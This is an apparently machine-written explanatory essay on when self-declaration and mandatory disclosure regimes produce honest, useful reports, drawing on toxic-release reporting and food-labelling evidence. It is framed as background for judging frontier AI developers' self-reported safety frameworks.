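# When self-declaration regimes work: evidence from disclosure-based regulation and what it means for frontier AI safety frameworks

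## What self-declaration regimes are and why a declarer would tell the truth

A self-declaration regime is a rule or programme under which the regulated party reports the facts about its own conduct or states that it complies. In the United States income tax system, for example, taxpayers report their own income and deductions, and the tax authority accepts most returns without an audit. Governments use such regimes largely because the regulated party already has the facts, whereas an inspector would have to collect them.

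Self-certification is a party's own statement that it or its product meets a standard, which the authorities accept without prior outside approval. A company that makes toasters for sale in the European Union, for example, declares for itself that they meet EU safety rules and applies the CE mark. Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to publish specified information, whether or not the publisher meets any standard. A cereal maker must print the sugar content on the box but may use as much sugar as it likes. According to the law review article *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, the defining feature of what it calls information-forcing regulation is that no further legal burden depends on what is disclosed. Both self-certification and mandatory disclosure are forms of self-declaration. The usual alternative is third-party certification, in which an outside body examines the product or firm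 and vouches for it. An accredited certifier, for instance, inspects a farm before the farmer may sell the crop as organic. Many schemes combine self-declaration with outside review, as when a listed company writes its own accounts and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them.

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how a developer of the most capable AI models will assess and limit catastrophic risks from those models. The developer writes the framework and usually runs the tests and reports on its own compliance, so readers have to decide how far to believe a party with a strong interest in the results.

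### From measurement to reaction

A declaration does good only after five steps: the declarer measures something, the declarer states the result, someone checks the statement, someone reads it, and the readers react in a way that gives the declarer a reason to behave differently. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), a comparison of eighteen disclosure policies, Fung, Graham and Weil describe the later steps as an "action cycle" that runs from the discloser to the user of the information and back. Their cases include failures at nearly every point.

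Measurement fails when a reported number changes but the thing it measures does not. Some American factories reported lower pollution after changing their estimating techniques or definitions. Fung and colleagues call these "paper reductions". The statement itself was false at Enron, an energy trading company whose executives hid huge losses from investors before it collapsed in 2001. Checking also failed at Enron, because its outside auditor approved the accounts.

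Even a completely truthful disclosure can be hard to understand. Since 1983, American employers have had to give workers data sheets on the hazardous chemicals they handle. One study cited in *Full Disclosure* found that workers could understand only about 60 percent of the information in them. A union's safety committee can sometimes help explain the rest, but well over 90 percent of workplaces have no union.

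The reaction to a disclosure can come too late to matter. American law requires large employers to give sixty days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, but by then management has long since made the decision. Declarers may also respond slowly or misread the reaction. Car manufacturers could not respond quickly when buyers avoided models with a high risk of rolling over, because a new design takes three or four years. A cereal maker whose sugary brands lose sales may blame a rival's advertising and leave the recipe unchanged.

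### Two tests of success

These failures fall under two tests, and much of the disagreement about disclosure comes from treating them as one. The first test is whether the declarations are informative, meaning accurate and complete enough for a reader to tell good performers from bad ones. The second is whether having to make declarations changes what declarers do.

The layoff notice informs workers but does not change what companies do. It is simple and easy for workers to obtain, and it correctly identifies which plants are about to close, but they still close. The Toxics Release Inventory, the US public register of factories' chemical releases, informed readers poorly but influenced some executives. It counted releases in pounds, and journalists treated the totals as a ranking of danger, so some factories were wrongly labelled the worst polluters. Readers could not reliably tell a dangerous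 plant from a merely large one. Yet when the law made chief executives sign their companies' reports, some said they had paid attention to total toxic pollution for the first time. The duty to sign affected those executives regardless of whether anyone read the reports.

Disclosure may also change behaviour in the wrong way. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish policies that have effects from effective policies, whose effects serve the policy's purpose. Their example is shoppers who read the nutrition label, switch to biscuits with less fat and sugar, and then eat enough extra to cancel the benefit. The problem is more serious in hospital reporting, where a surgeon whose death rate is public can lower it by operating better or by turning away the sickest patients.

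Fung and colleagues argue that for a disclosure policy to be effective, the information must become "embedded" in decisions that people already make. It must help users get something they want, fit the time, place and format in which they decide, and be easy enough for them to understand. The hygiene grades that Los Angeles County restaurants post in their windows meet all three conditions. Diners want to avoid dirty kitchens, they see the grade when choosing where to eat, and they know letter grades from school. The same conditions apply to the discloser, who must care about users' responses, be able to act on them and interpret them correctly. A company may react to bad publicity about its emissions, but it is unlikely to react when neighbours quietly move away, because their departure does not affect its business. These neighbours suffer third-party harm, which is harm to people who do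 not buy from, work for or invest in the declarer.

Fung and colleagues rated eight American policies against this account, using the evaluations available at the time. They judged three highly effective (corporate financial reporting, the Los Angeles restaurant grades and mortgage lending disclosure), three moderately effective (nutrition labels, toxic pollution reporting and workplace chemical disclosure) and two ineffective (layoff notices and the reporting of cardiac surgery results in New York and Pennsylvania). The ratings broadly followed the degree of embedding, but the same people scored both, which weakens the confirmation. The underlying studies also conflict. Fung and colleagues list four studies that found the cardiac surgery reports effective, yet they rate the policy ineffective.

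Another limit matters more for anyone designing a self-declaration regime. The account of embedding assumes that the new information is accurate, so the ratings are mainly evidence about whether disclosure changes behaviour, and much less about whether declarers tell the truth. Restaurant grades, for example, come from public inspectors, and the restaurants themselves declare nothing. The success of those grades shows that a credible, well-placed signal can be effective, but it doesn't show how to get such a signal from the party being judged.

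Few borrowers look at mortgage lending data, and banks pay little attention to it from day to day. The data matters when a bank wants to merge, because a separate statute then lets regulators and community groups hold its lending record against it. This fits the conclusion of *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, which is more pessimistic than Fung and colleagues about disclosure in general. Drawing on case studies from environmental law, the article argues that disclosure seldom produces lasting change by shaming firms, swaying consumers or lowering share prices. It is more promising where it feeds into other law, for instance by giving a regulator an opening to negotiate or by preparing the way for a binding rule. The two works disagree about how often disclosure succeeds, but in both, success depends a good deal on whether some identifiable reader has the power to act.

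### Unravelling: why silence might not pay

Economic theory offers a reason to expect honest disclosure with very little regulation. Take four firms, numbered 4, 3, 2 and 1 by the quality of their products. Each firm knows its own quality, buyers do not, and buyers pay in proportion to the quality they expect. Buyers first assume that a silent firm has average quality, which is 2.5. Firms 4 and 3 are better than that, so they disclose. The two remaining firms average 1.5, so buyers lower their estimate to 1.5, and firm 2 now gains by disclosing too. Only firm 1 is left, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. It works for any number of firms, because the best firm in any silent group of unequal quality is above the group's average and gains by disclosing.

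Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the result does not require competition. He considered a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, the kind of seller with the most to gain from misleading people. The monopolist sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If he labels a box as having at least six apples, a rational buyer concludes that it has exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer always assumes the worst that is consistent with the label, so the seller can do no better than state the true number. Under these conditions, a law against lying is enough to make the seller disclose, and a duty to disclose adds nothing.

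In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of his data about a product but may not misreport it. If the buyer treats any missing data as unfavourable, the salesman does best to reveal everything relevant.

The argument depends on assumptions that a regulator cannot take for granted. One is that disclosure costs little. If it costs the equivalent of 0.6 units of quality, firm 4 still discloses, and firm 3 does too once firm 4 has left the silent group. But firm 2 would end up with 1.4 by disclosing, less than the 1.5 that buyers presume of a silent firm, so it stays silent and buyers cannot distinguish it from firm 1. Another assumption is that buyers notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it. If disclosure is free but six buyers in ten still treat a silent firm as average (2.5) while the other four presume 1.5, silence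 is worth 2.1 on average. Firm 2 would get only 2 by disclosing, so it again stays silent.

Milgrom stated that the buyer must be able to verify both the product data and the salesman's claim "I have reported everything I know". He also analysed a buyer who can absorb only k facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable facts. The buyer expects this and discounts for it, but never sees the rest. Such a declaration is true but incomplete, which is a reason for a regime to specify the items a declarer must report.

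Good performers may also have a reason to stay quiet. In Rick Harbaugh and Theodore To's model in *False Modesty* (2005), readers have some information of their own about the sender, and among senders with good news, the weakest have the strongest incentive to announce it. An announcement can therefore make the sender look weak. A duty to disclose helps strong performers here, because nobody can mistake compliance for boasting.

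*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the central prediction in a laboratory. A sender chose whether to reveal private information, and a receiver then acted on the disclosure or the silence. Unravelling was incomplete, as senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so senders with unfavourable information had good reason to stay silent.

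The receivers lacked suspicion when they did not get repeated feedback, so the result is more worrying for declarations whose readers seldom learn the outcome. A diner may learn something from a bad meal, but someone who reads a declaration about rare accidents could go for decades without finding out whether silence was a bad sign. A two-person game leaves out the analysts, journalists and rivals who might point out an omission in a real market, and the problem is probably smaller where such people are active. Even so, the experiment is a reason to require disclosure by law instead of trusting readers to penalise silence.

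### When the declarer can lie

Grossman and Milgrom both rule out false statements. Grossman could do so because he limited this part of his argument to facts that anyone can verify afterwards at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. An honest seller can promise to take the diamond back if it proves lighter than he said, and buyers will disbelieve a seller who will not make that promise. Grossman contrasted this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. Many of the declarations that regulators rely on fall between these two cases, because they can be checked, but checking costs money and sometimes misses a false statement.

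For such declarations, a simple comparison of costs and benefits gives the condition for honesty. Let G be the gain from a false statement, p the chance that someone catches and penalises the declarer, F the penalty, and R the trade or standing that the declarer loses on being caught. The expected cost of lying is p × (F + R), so telling the truth pays when

p × (F + R) > G.

Suppose a false statement would save a company $5 million and the chance of being caught and penalised is 10 percent. The penalty and lost business together must exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable on average. The threshold is $10 million if the chance is 50 percent, and $500 million if it is 1 percent, which may be more than the company is worth. A company cannot pay more than it has, so beyond some point a regulator cannot make up for weak checking with heavier penalties. If being caught also costs the company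 its $5 million gain, the threshold in the 10 percent case falls only from $50 million to $45 million.

The value of p is easy to overestimate because it is several probabilities multiplied together. If a regulator examines 25 percent of declarations, detects 80 percent of the falsehoods in them, and half of the detected cases end in a penalty, then p is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 10 percent. An agency that doubles its inspections but seldom completes a prosecution may raise p very little.

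The inequality applies to deliberate lies by a declarer who weighs financial gains against financial losses. It does not cover honest mistakes or a firm that avoids learning something it would have to report. Grossman's seller knows how many apples are in the box, but a company that has never measured its emissions can truthfully declare that it knows of no problem, so a regime often has to require the measurement as well as the statement.

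Unravelling also makes lying more tempting. While buyers assume that a silent firm is average, they treat firm 1 as a 2.5, so it would gain 1.5 units by passing itself off as a 4. Once buyers assume that a silent firm is the worst, it would gain 3 units from the same lie. A legal duty to disclose has a similar effect because it removes the option of saying nothing. A legislator who adds such a duty without strengthening the checks may therefore get more declarations and more false ones.

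Each design decision in a self-declaration regime affects one or more of these terms. Requiring a specific quantity that an outsider can re-measure raises p, and so do random spot checks, in which someone other than the declarer inspects or re-measures a sample of declarations. Letting the declarer choose and pay the checker may lower p. Rewards for employees who report falsehoods raise p, and fines and personal liability for executives raise F. R depends on readers who notice a false declaration and can take their business or goodwill elsewhere. When most of the danger is to third parties, the people at risk have no business to withdraw, so R will be small unless customers, investors or officials act on their behalf.

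## Testing whether declarations are true: the record in environmental reporting

A regulator can only penalise a false declaration if somebody can tell that it is false. Pollution reports are a good place to study how outsiders check declarations, because chemicals leave traces that other people can measure. Since the early years of the Toxics Release Inventory, researchers and government auditors have compared its figures with air monitor readings, asked plants why their numbers changed, and searched the data for patterns that genuine figures would be unlikely to have.

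### How the Inventory gets its numbers

Congress created the Inventory in 1986, two years after methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A serious release at another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, soon followed. According to Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, the two incidents added urgency to the claim that communities had a right to know about hazardous chemicals nearby. Most of the new law dealt with emergency planning. The duty to publish routine releases was added at the last minute, according to Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, and neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest in it.

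The law at first covered manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees. A plant had to report on a listed chemical if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or otherwise used more than 10,000 pounds. It filed a separate form for each chemical, stating how much it released to air, water and land. About 23,000 facilities filed reports for 1999.

Most of the figures are estimates. To limit the cost to industry, Congress let companies choose among several estimating techniques. A common one uses an emission factor, which is the average release expected from a given process. If the factor for a paint line is 2 pounds of solvent vapour per ton of paint, a plant that sprays 500 tons reports 1,000 pounds. The plant may do this sum correctly and still report a figure that is far from its true release, because its equipment leaks more than average or because the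 factor describes the factories of forty years ago. EPA's inspector general found in 2006 that emission factors had significantly underestimated pollution from several industries, according to the investigative news organisation ProPublica. EPA later warned that many of the factors should be used only as a last resort.

Another technique is the mass balance, in which the plant adds up what came in, subtracts what left in products and waste, and treats the remainder as the release. A committee of the US National Academies considered whether outsiders could use this method to check the reports. Its *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* gives the hypothetical case of a lock factory that buys 30,000 pounds of solvent to clean its locks and sends 2,000 pounds away as waste. The method works well here because the other 28,000 pounds must have evaporated.

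A mass balance fails when the release is a tiny share of the total. One facility produced 5 million pounds of ethylene a day. Even if its accounts balanced to within 1 percent, 50,000 pounds a day would remain unexplained. Recognised calculations, confirmed by monitoring, put the emissions at 191 pounds. At two other facilities, the subtraction gave emissions of minus 189,000 pounds, which would mean the plants were removing the chemical from the air. The committee concluded that mass balances could expose gross errors but could not generally establish whether a release figure was accurate. Direct measurement was better, although there might be no satisfactory way to measure some listed chemicals.

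### Comparing reports with measurements

Outsiders can use air monitors to check a plant's reported emissions without relying on the plant's own calculations. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with the concentrations that EPA's own monitors recorded. The comparison covered plants within a fixed distance of a monitor, as the book chapter *Validity and Self-Reported Data* explains. Plants had reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always record similar falls in concentration.

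This is reason to doubt the size of the reported improvement, but it does not show that any particular plant misreported its emissions. A monitor also measures pollution from traffic and from businesses too small to report. Suppose a plant produces 40 percent of the benzene at a monitor and truthfully reports that it has halved its emissions. If nothing else changes, the monitor will show a fall of only 20 percent. The comparison is more convincing when the monitor is close to the plant and other sources contribute little or can be subtracted.

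Since 2018, EPA has required oil refineries to measure benzene, which causes leukaemia, along their boundary fences. The Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, used these measurements to check the emissions that three refineries had reported for 2019. According to Oil & Gas Watch, the group's news site, air pollution modellers Andrew Gray and Ranajit Sahu entered each refinery's reported emissions into the dispersion model that EPA uses for its own health assessments. The model calculated how much benzene those emissions should produce at the fence. Gray and Sahu then compared this prediction with the actual readings, after subtracting the benzene that came from nearby sources.

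Benzene readings were 7 times the model's prediction at Houston Refining, 27 times at the Navajo refinery in New Mexico and 28 times at the Pasadena refinery in Texas. Ordinary measurement noise is unlikely to explain gaps this large, so the ratios are good evidence that these refineries' reports were much too low. They are weaker evidence of the exact shortfall, because a ratio of concentrations equals a ratio of emissions only if the model is right about where the benzene escapes and how the wind carries it. A leak at ground level beside a monitor, for example, raises the reading much more than the same leak from a tall chimney. Three refineries are also too few to support an estimate for the industry, and the account comes from a group that had sued EPA to obtain the monitoring rule.

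Some of the missing benzene came from accidents that are easy to leave out of an annual estimate. Gray calculated that a leaking tank at the Navajo refinery released more than eight tons between late March and May 2019, over three times what the refinery reported for the entire year. The monitoring rule requires refineries to look for the cause when the annual average at the fence exceeds 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The owner had to investigate, found the leak and took the tank out of service.

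### Asking plants why their figures changed

Monitors are expensive, and a cheaper check is to ask the plants whose figures changed most why they changed. Auditors used this method to find many of the paper reductions described earlier. Releases reported in the Inventory fell by 1.7 billion pounds, or 35 percent, between 1988 and 1992. *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that neither EPA nor the states had verified the decrease.

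A single change in EPA's instructions accounted for more than 27 percent of the decline in reported releases between 1988 and 1991. In 1989, the agency allowed plants to report ammonium sulfate as ammonia, since ammonia was the substance of concern. Reported releases of ammonium sulfate fell from over 600 million pounds in 1988 to 17.7 million in 1990, while reported ammonia rose by about 190 million. The result was a net reduction of roughly 400 million pounds without any plant having to deceive anyone.

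Other reductions on paper came from the plants' own choice of estimating method. A factory in Virginia reported that its methanol releases had dropped from 6.1 million pounds to 2.4 million in a year, and state officials traced the drop to a new estimating method. In an EPA-funded sample, 24 percent of facilities had changed their method between 1989 and 1990. Some of those changes raised the reported figure, but the net effect appeared to be a 27 percent decrease. But when the paper industry's trade association adopted new methods for 1994, some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold.

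GAO also found reductions that were real but had little to do with pollution control. More than half of Virginia's drop in air releases between 1988 and 1991 came from one facility that the state had forced to close. Other plants described genuine improvements. One credited new burners with cutting its chlorine releases by 27 million pounds.

It is harder to tell how much of the later decline existed only on paper. *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) reported a telephone survey of facilities, but later accounts of its results differ widely. Graham and Miller write that paper changes accounted for half of the reductions between 1991 and 1994, while Currie and Schmieder write that changes in operations and production explained over 90 percent. The figures probably differ because Graham and Miller are discussing waste, most of which plants recycle or treat,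 and Currie and Schmieder are discussing releases, which make up only about a tenth of waste. A plant can greatly reduce its reported waste without changing its releases by relabeling its recycling as part of the production process, which it need not report.

Audits of this kind have two weaknesses. Auditors usually depend on the plant's explanation, and they notice a plant only when its reported figure changes. They will therefore miss a refinery that reports one seventh of its benzene emissions every year.

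### Looking for suspicious digits

A statistical test can cover thousands of reports without a visit or a phone call. It relies on Benford's law, a regularity in the leading digits of many large collections of numbers. One might expect each digit from 1 to 9 to come first in about 11 percent of cases. In data that range from very small to very large values, the expected share of figures that begin with the digit d is instead

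log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

This gives 30.1 percent for 1, 17.6 percent for 2 and only 4.6 percent for 9. Growth gives an intuitive reason. A quantity that rises by 10 percent a year begins with a 1 for just over seven years, while it goes from 100 to 200, but begins with a 9 for little more than one year, while it goes from 900 to 1,000. People who invent figures tend to spread the leading digits too evenly, so a poor match with the law may be a sign that someone made the figures up.

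Not every honest data set follows Benford's law, under which leading digits become steadily rarer from 1 to 9, so de Marchi and Hamilton first checked the concentrations measured by monitors. If a chemical's measured concentrations followed the law, they expected its reported emissions to follow it too. The reported emissions of lead and nitric acid did not, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test cannot establish whether plants meant to mislead, because plants that used the same crude formula with rounded inputs could also produce an odd pattern.

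Reported emissions can match Benford's law and still be wrong. If every figure in a set that follows the law is multiplied by the same number, the result still follows it, which is why the law holds whether emissions are measured in pounds or kilograms. So if every plant reported exactly half of its emissions, or used an emission factor that was half what it should be, the test would not detect the underreporting.

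That limit matters for the most favourable study of the Inventory. In *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law*, Osiecki, Hussaini and colleagues (2024) examined 7,684 facilities in areas with declared flood disasters. The leading digits of the facilities' total releases matched Benford's law closely, differing by an average of about a third of a percentage point per digit. The researchers infer that widespread error or manipulation is absent, but note that the result does not confirm any individual value. Their explanation of the significance tests is confused, so the small gap is better evidence than the tests. It counts against large-scale invention of numbers, but provides almost no evidence on whether facilities share a tendency to estimate too low.

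This result also doesn't contradict the earlier one for lead. Osiecki and colleagues added up all the chemicals at each facility, and a few hundred pounds of lead barely affect the total at a plant that releases 50,000 pounds of solvent. Even if they had kept the chemicals separate, pooling the records would have hidden a problem with just one of them. If one chemical supplied 5 percent of the records and only 20 percent of its figures began with 1, while all the others followed Benford's law, the overall share of leading 1s would be 29.6 percent instead of 30.1.

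Lead reporting may also have improved in the meantime. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied Benford's law to lead reports from before and after a 2001 change in EPA's rules and found that accuracy rose significantly. This puzzled them because plants faced stricter demands to cut lead, while the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently fallen. If plants simply weighed the gains from lying against the losses, their reports should have become less accurate.

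Their explanation is that the new rule led companies to invest in the staff and systems needed to report lead properly, and that public concern about lead had grown. If so, much of the earlier inaccuracy was not deliberate, and better record-keeping improved accuracy where penalties had not. But the rule also sharply lowered the amount of lead at which a plant had to report, which may complicate this explanation. New, smaller reporters widen the range of values, which can bring the digits closer to Benford's law even if the old reporters are no more careful than before.

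A related test is to look for reported values that cluster just below a legal limit. If the limit is 9 and forty plants report between 8.8 and 9 while only three report between 9 and 9.2, some of the forty are probably aiming at the limit. They may be adjusting their figures or cutting their emissions just enough to comply, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. The test also requires data from both sides of the limit. A factory that keeps its use of a chemical slightly under 25,000 pounds can drop out of the Inventory, and the Inventory does not record how much of a chemical plants use, so the test cannot detect this.

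### False, mistaken and missing declarations

These tests can show that a figure is probably wrong, but not that anyone lied. A false declaration deserves punishment only if whoever made it knew it was false. Even two contradictory figures from the same company do not prove that the company knew, as ProPublica found when it investigated a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon.

Boeing's factory overstated its chromium pollution to EPA for four years, against its own interest. It reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. One form of chromium is a potent carcinogen, and the reporters thought they had found a public health disaster. But in 2016 the factory had told Oregon's regulator that it released 0.53 pounds of that form, and this figure was right. In its EPA reports, Boeing had begun counting all the chromium materials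 it bought and had forgotten to subtract what stayed on the aircraft or in its pollution filters.

EPA had a system for catching such errors. EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, as of January 2017, lists automatic searches for large changes, identical figures in successive years and conflicts with other EPA data. EPA staff contacted Boeing about its figures, but Boeing replied that they were accurate and the agency apparently did not pursue the matter. Oregon's regulator, by contrast, requires each plant to submit the calculations behind its estimate and then checks them, which enabled the reporters to find the mistake.

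ProPublica then contacted the 200 facilities that appeared to create the highest cancer risks. Of the 109 that answered, 29 percent admitted errors in their reports, many of them trivial, such as a number in the wrong box. That rate can't be applied to the Inventory as a whole, because choosing facilities with the highest reported risks selects for those that overstated their releases. Operators that overstated their releases also have an incentive to correct the record when a journalist calls, while those that understated them have an incentive to confirm the reported figure.

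Heavier fines would do little to prevent mistakes like Boeing's, and might discourage companies from correcting them. It would help more to require companies to submit their calculations with their results, and to provide better emission factors and clearer forms. On the Inventory's form, for example, a plant cannot report the carcinogenic type of chromium separately from the harmless type. When a company changes its estimating method, a regulator could require it to recalculate the previous year's figure with the new method, so that readers could see how much of the change in reported emissions was real.

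Deliberate falsehood needs a different response, and it is hard to prove when companies report estimates. Falsifying a report to the federal government is a crime, but if nobody has measured the release, EPA can hardly prove what the true figure was, let alone that the company knew it. According to ProPublica, the agency's penalties under the programme are almost always for failing to report and seldom for reporting the wrong amount. A company that picks whichever permitted method gives the lowest figure has arguably not lied at all. Requiring measurements, at least from the largest sources, therefore helps against liars as well as bad formulas, because a company would have to contradict the measurements to lie.

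Auditors who examine only the submitted forms will not find missing declarations. In the programme's first five years, EPA carried out more than 3,200 inspections and fined 683 facilities for failing to report. Currie and Schmieder cite a study of a search for non-reporters in Minnesota. The search found many, but they tended to be small polluters whose absence hardly affected the totals.

The law itself allowed far larger omissions. Metal mines and power stations did not have to report until 1998. For 1999, according to Graham and Miller, 108 metal mines reported 4 billion pounds of releases, mostly metals in rock and ore waste placed on land at the mine. The roughly 20,700 manufacturing plants that the Inventory had covered from the start reported a total of 2.3 billion pounds. Even if all those plants had reported perfectly for a decade, the Inventory would have been a badly incomplete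 record of the country's toxic releases, and only changing who had to report could correct that.

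## Choosing what must be declared: the record in food labelling

Outsiders could show that three refineries had reported too little benzene because the refineries had declared a quantity and monitors at the fence measured the same chemical. Regulators do not always ask for quantities, and food law has examples of three kinds of declaration. A soup maker prints the milligrams of sodium on the tin, which is a measured number on a common scale. A beef company prints "raised without antibiotics" on the packet, which is a claim in words. A cannery writes its own plan for keeping dangerous bacteria out of its tins and then has to follow it. Each kind gives a checker something different to test and leaves the declarer a different way to comply without informing anyone.

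### Numbers and their tolerances

US law lets food makers choose how to arrive at the figures on a nutrition label, either by laboratory analysis or by calculation from the recipe's ingredients, but it fixes the test used to check them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes twelve packs from twelve randomly chosen cases in one lot, mixes them into a single sample and compares the sample with the label, according to its *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998). The measured calories, sugars, fat, cholesterol or sodium may be no more than 120 percent of the declared amount. Naturally occurring vitamins, protein and fibre must reach at least 80 percent of the declared amount, and those the maker has added must reach 100 percent. If a maker declares 6 grams of fat and the laboratory finds 8, the measured amount is 133 percent of the declared amount and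 the label fails.

The tolerance allows for natural variation between batches of ingredients, but it also lets makers report figures more favourable than the true ones. A snack that always contains 119 calories can be labelled as containing 100 and pass every test.

American food labels were mostly accurate when FDA last tested a broad sample, in 1996. The agency ran more than 2,000 tests on 300 products from shop shelves. According to HHS (1996), FDA's parent department, 91 percent of the tests found the label accurate, up from 87 percent in 1994. The rate was 93 percent for calories and 96 percent for total fat. It is unclear whether labels stayed that accurate. GAO found in 2008 that FDA's testing since 2000 had been limited, and later reported, according to Baking Business, that the agency had done no random sampling of labels since 1996.

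Canadian inspectors tested more recently and found more errors. *Accuracy of Canadian Food Labels for Sodium Content of Food* (Fitzpatrick, Arcand and colleagues, 2014) covers 1,010 products that the inspectors sampled between 2006 and 2010. In 16.7 percent of them, the laboratory found at least one nutrient more than 20 percent above the amount on the label. The inspectors had chosen some of the products because of complaints, so the rate for the whole market may be lower. The inspectors counted only excesses as failures, so every failing product was bound to contain too much of something rather than too little, a result that Fitzpatrick and colleagues stress.

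The averages are better evidence that the errors favoured the makers. On average, products contained about 8 percent more calories and nearly 7 percent more sodium than their labels stated. Seventeen labels understated calories by more than 50 per portion, while only five overstated them by that much. For sugar, saturated fat and trans fat, however, the labels were close to accurate on average.

Errors on English menus follow a different pattern. Since April 2022, food businesses in England with more than 250 employees have had to print calories on their menus. *Accuracy of menu calorie labelling in the England out-of-home food sector* (Finlay, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory measurements of the energy in 300 dishes and drinks bought at 60 outlets. The menu figure for 35 percent of the items was wrong by more than the permitted 20 percent. Menus overstated calories by that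 much about twice as often as they understated them, which does not suggest that restaurants were trying to make their food look healthier. Uneven portions and crude recipe calculations probably explain most of the errors. Enforcement officers are unlikely to find these errors, because the official guidance tells officers to check that the labels are present and the calculation method is suitable, but does not suggest that they test the food.

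Random errors like the English ones are worse for a shopper comparing two products than a uniform bias. If every maker understates calories by 8 percent, the snack with fewer calories still has the lower number on its label, but the ranking becomes unreliable if each label may be a quarter too high or too low. A uniform bias matters more to someone who adds up a day's calories or sodium, and to a government that uses labels to monitor the national diet.

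If makers chose their own units, they could also prevent buyers from comparing products, even with accurate figures. A biscuit maker could halve the calories per serving by declaring a serving to be one biscuit instead of two. US rules therefore set standard amounts for each type of food, from which makers must work out their serving sizes.

### When makers may stay silent

Until the 1990s, most American food makers could choose whether to print nutrition figures. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined label information for salad dressings with supermarket scanner data from before and after labels became compulsory. Under the voluntary rules, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the fattier ones did not, so unravelling had begun.

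The unravelling had also stopped early. The unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat, and shoppers could not tell a moderately fatty one from the worst. Mathios found that the dressings with the most fat lost a significant share of their sales once the law required every maker to disclose. This would not have happened if shoppers had already assumed the worst of an unlabelled bottle. A before-and-after comparison cannot fully exclude other causes, such as a general turn against fatty food in those years, but the pattern is what we would expect if unravelling had been incomplete.

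Australia and New Zealand have since run a much larger test, the Health Star Rating, which their governments introduced in 2014. It uses a formula to score a food's nutritional content from half a star to five stars, and makers choose whether to print the stars on the front of the pack. *Selective industry adoption of a voluntary front-of-pack nutrition label* (Keaney, Maganja and colleagues, 2024) calculated the scores of nearly 22,000 Australian supermarket products, including those whose makers had chosen not to display them.

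| Product's score in 2023 | Share displaying the stars |
|---|---|
| 5 stars | 61 percent |
| 3.5 stars or more | 53 percent |
| 3 stars or less | 24 percent |
| Half a star | 16 percent |

Products that displayed their star ratings averaged 3.4 stars, while those that did not averaged 2.4. A shopper who knew this would take a missing rating as a sign of a low one, so every product with 2.5 stars or more would gain by displaying its rating. Yet 39 percent of five-star products carried no stars, which the theory does not easily explain, since their manufacturers should have been the first to disclose. Perhaps many shoppers ignore the stars, or companies with a mixed range prefer not to draw attention to their products without stars.

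The cost of printing new labels does not explain why makers leave the stars off. In 2016 the Australian government introduced a new country-of-origin label, compulsory for most foods and voluntary for some. *Voluntary versus mandatory food labels, Australia* (Jones, Maganja and colleagues, 2024) tracked the origin label and the stars in the same shops. By 2023 makers had put the origin label on 93 percent of the products that required it and 48 percent of those that did not. Half of all products eligible for both schemes had the new origin label but no stars. Their makers could have added the stars for little extra when they redesigned the packet for the origin label.

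In 2020 ministers also set an uptake target of 70 percent for November 2025 and said they would consider making the stars compulsory if makers missed it. According to Health Star Rating (2026), the scheme's official site, makers reached 39 percent in Australia and 36 percent in New Zealand. The threat gave a maker of half-star products little reason to hurry, since at worst it would later have to display the rating that ministers were already asking it to display. On 13 February 2026 ministers asked the regulator to prepare a proposal for a compulsory scheme (Health Star Rating, 2026). This starts the process of changing the law but does not oblige anyone to display a rating.

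Making the rating mandatory will not fix a weakness in how it is calculated. Sugar, sodium, saturated fat and calories lower the rating, while fibre, protein, fruit and vegetables raise it, so a company can formulate a product whose good ingredients offset the bad (University of Sydney, 2026). A cereal maker that adds fibre may gain stars without removing any sugar. The stars would be correct, and a laboratory could confirm every figure behind them, but a shopper worried about sugar would learn more from the small print on the back.

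### What the labels changed

Compulsory labels may affect what companies put in food more than what people choose. In *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* (2000), US Department of Agriculture economists Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff suggested that manufacturers might react before consumers did. They also judged labels better at filling gaps in buyers' knowledge than at preventing harm to others. A label can help a shopper avoid salt, but it does much less to stop a farm from polluting a river.

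Later evidence fits the prediction about manufacturers fairly well. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies published since 1990. Labelling reduced consumers' energy intake by 6.6 percent and their fat intake by 10.6 percent, and they ate more vegetables. It had no significant effect on their intake of sodium, saturated fat, carbohydrate, fruit or whole grains, according to the World Obesity Federation's summary of the paper. Manufacturers, meanwhile, cut the sodium in their products by 8.9 percent and the artificial trans fat by 64.3 percent. The figures for manufacturers come from only a handful of studies. Trans fat was also the subject of health campaigns and legal restrictions during the same period, so labelling probably does not account for the whole reduction.

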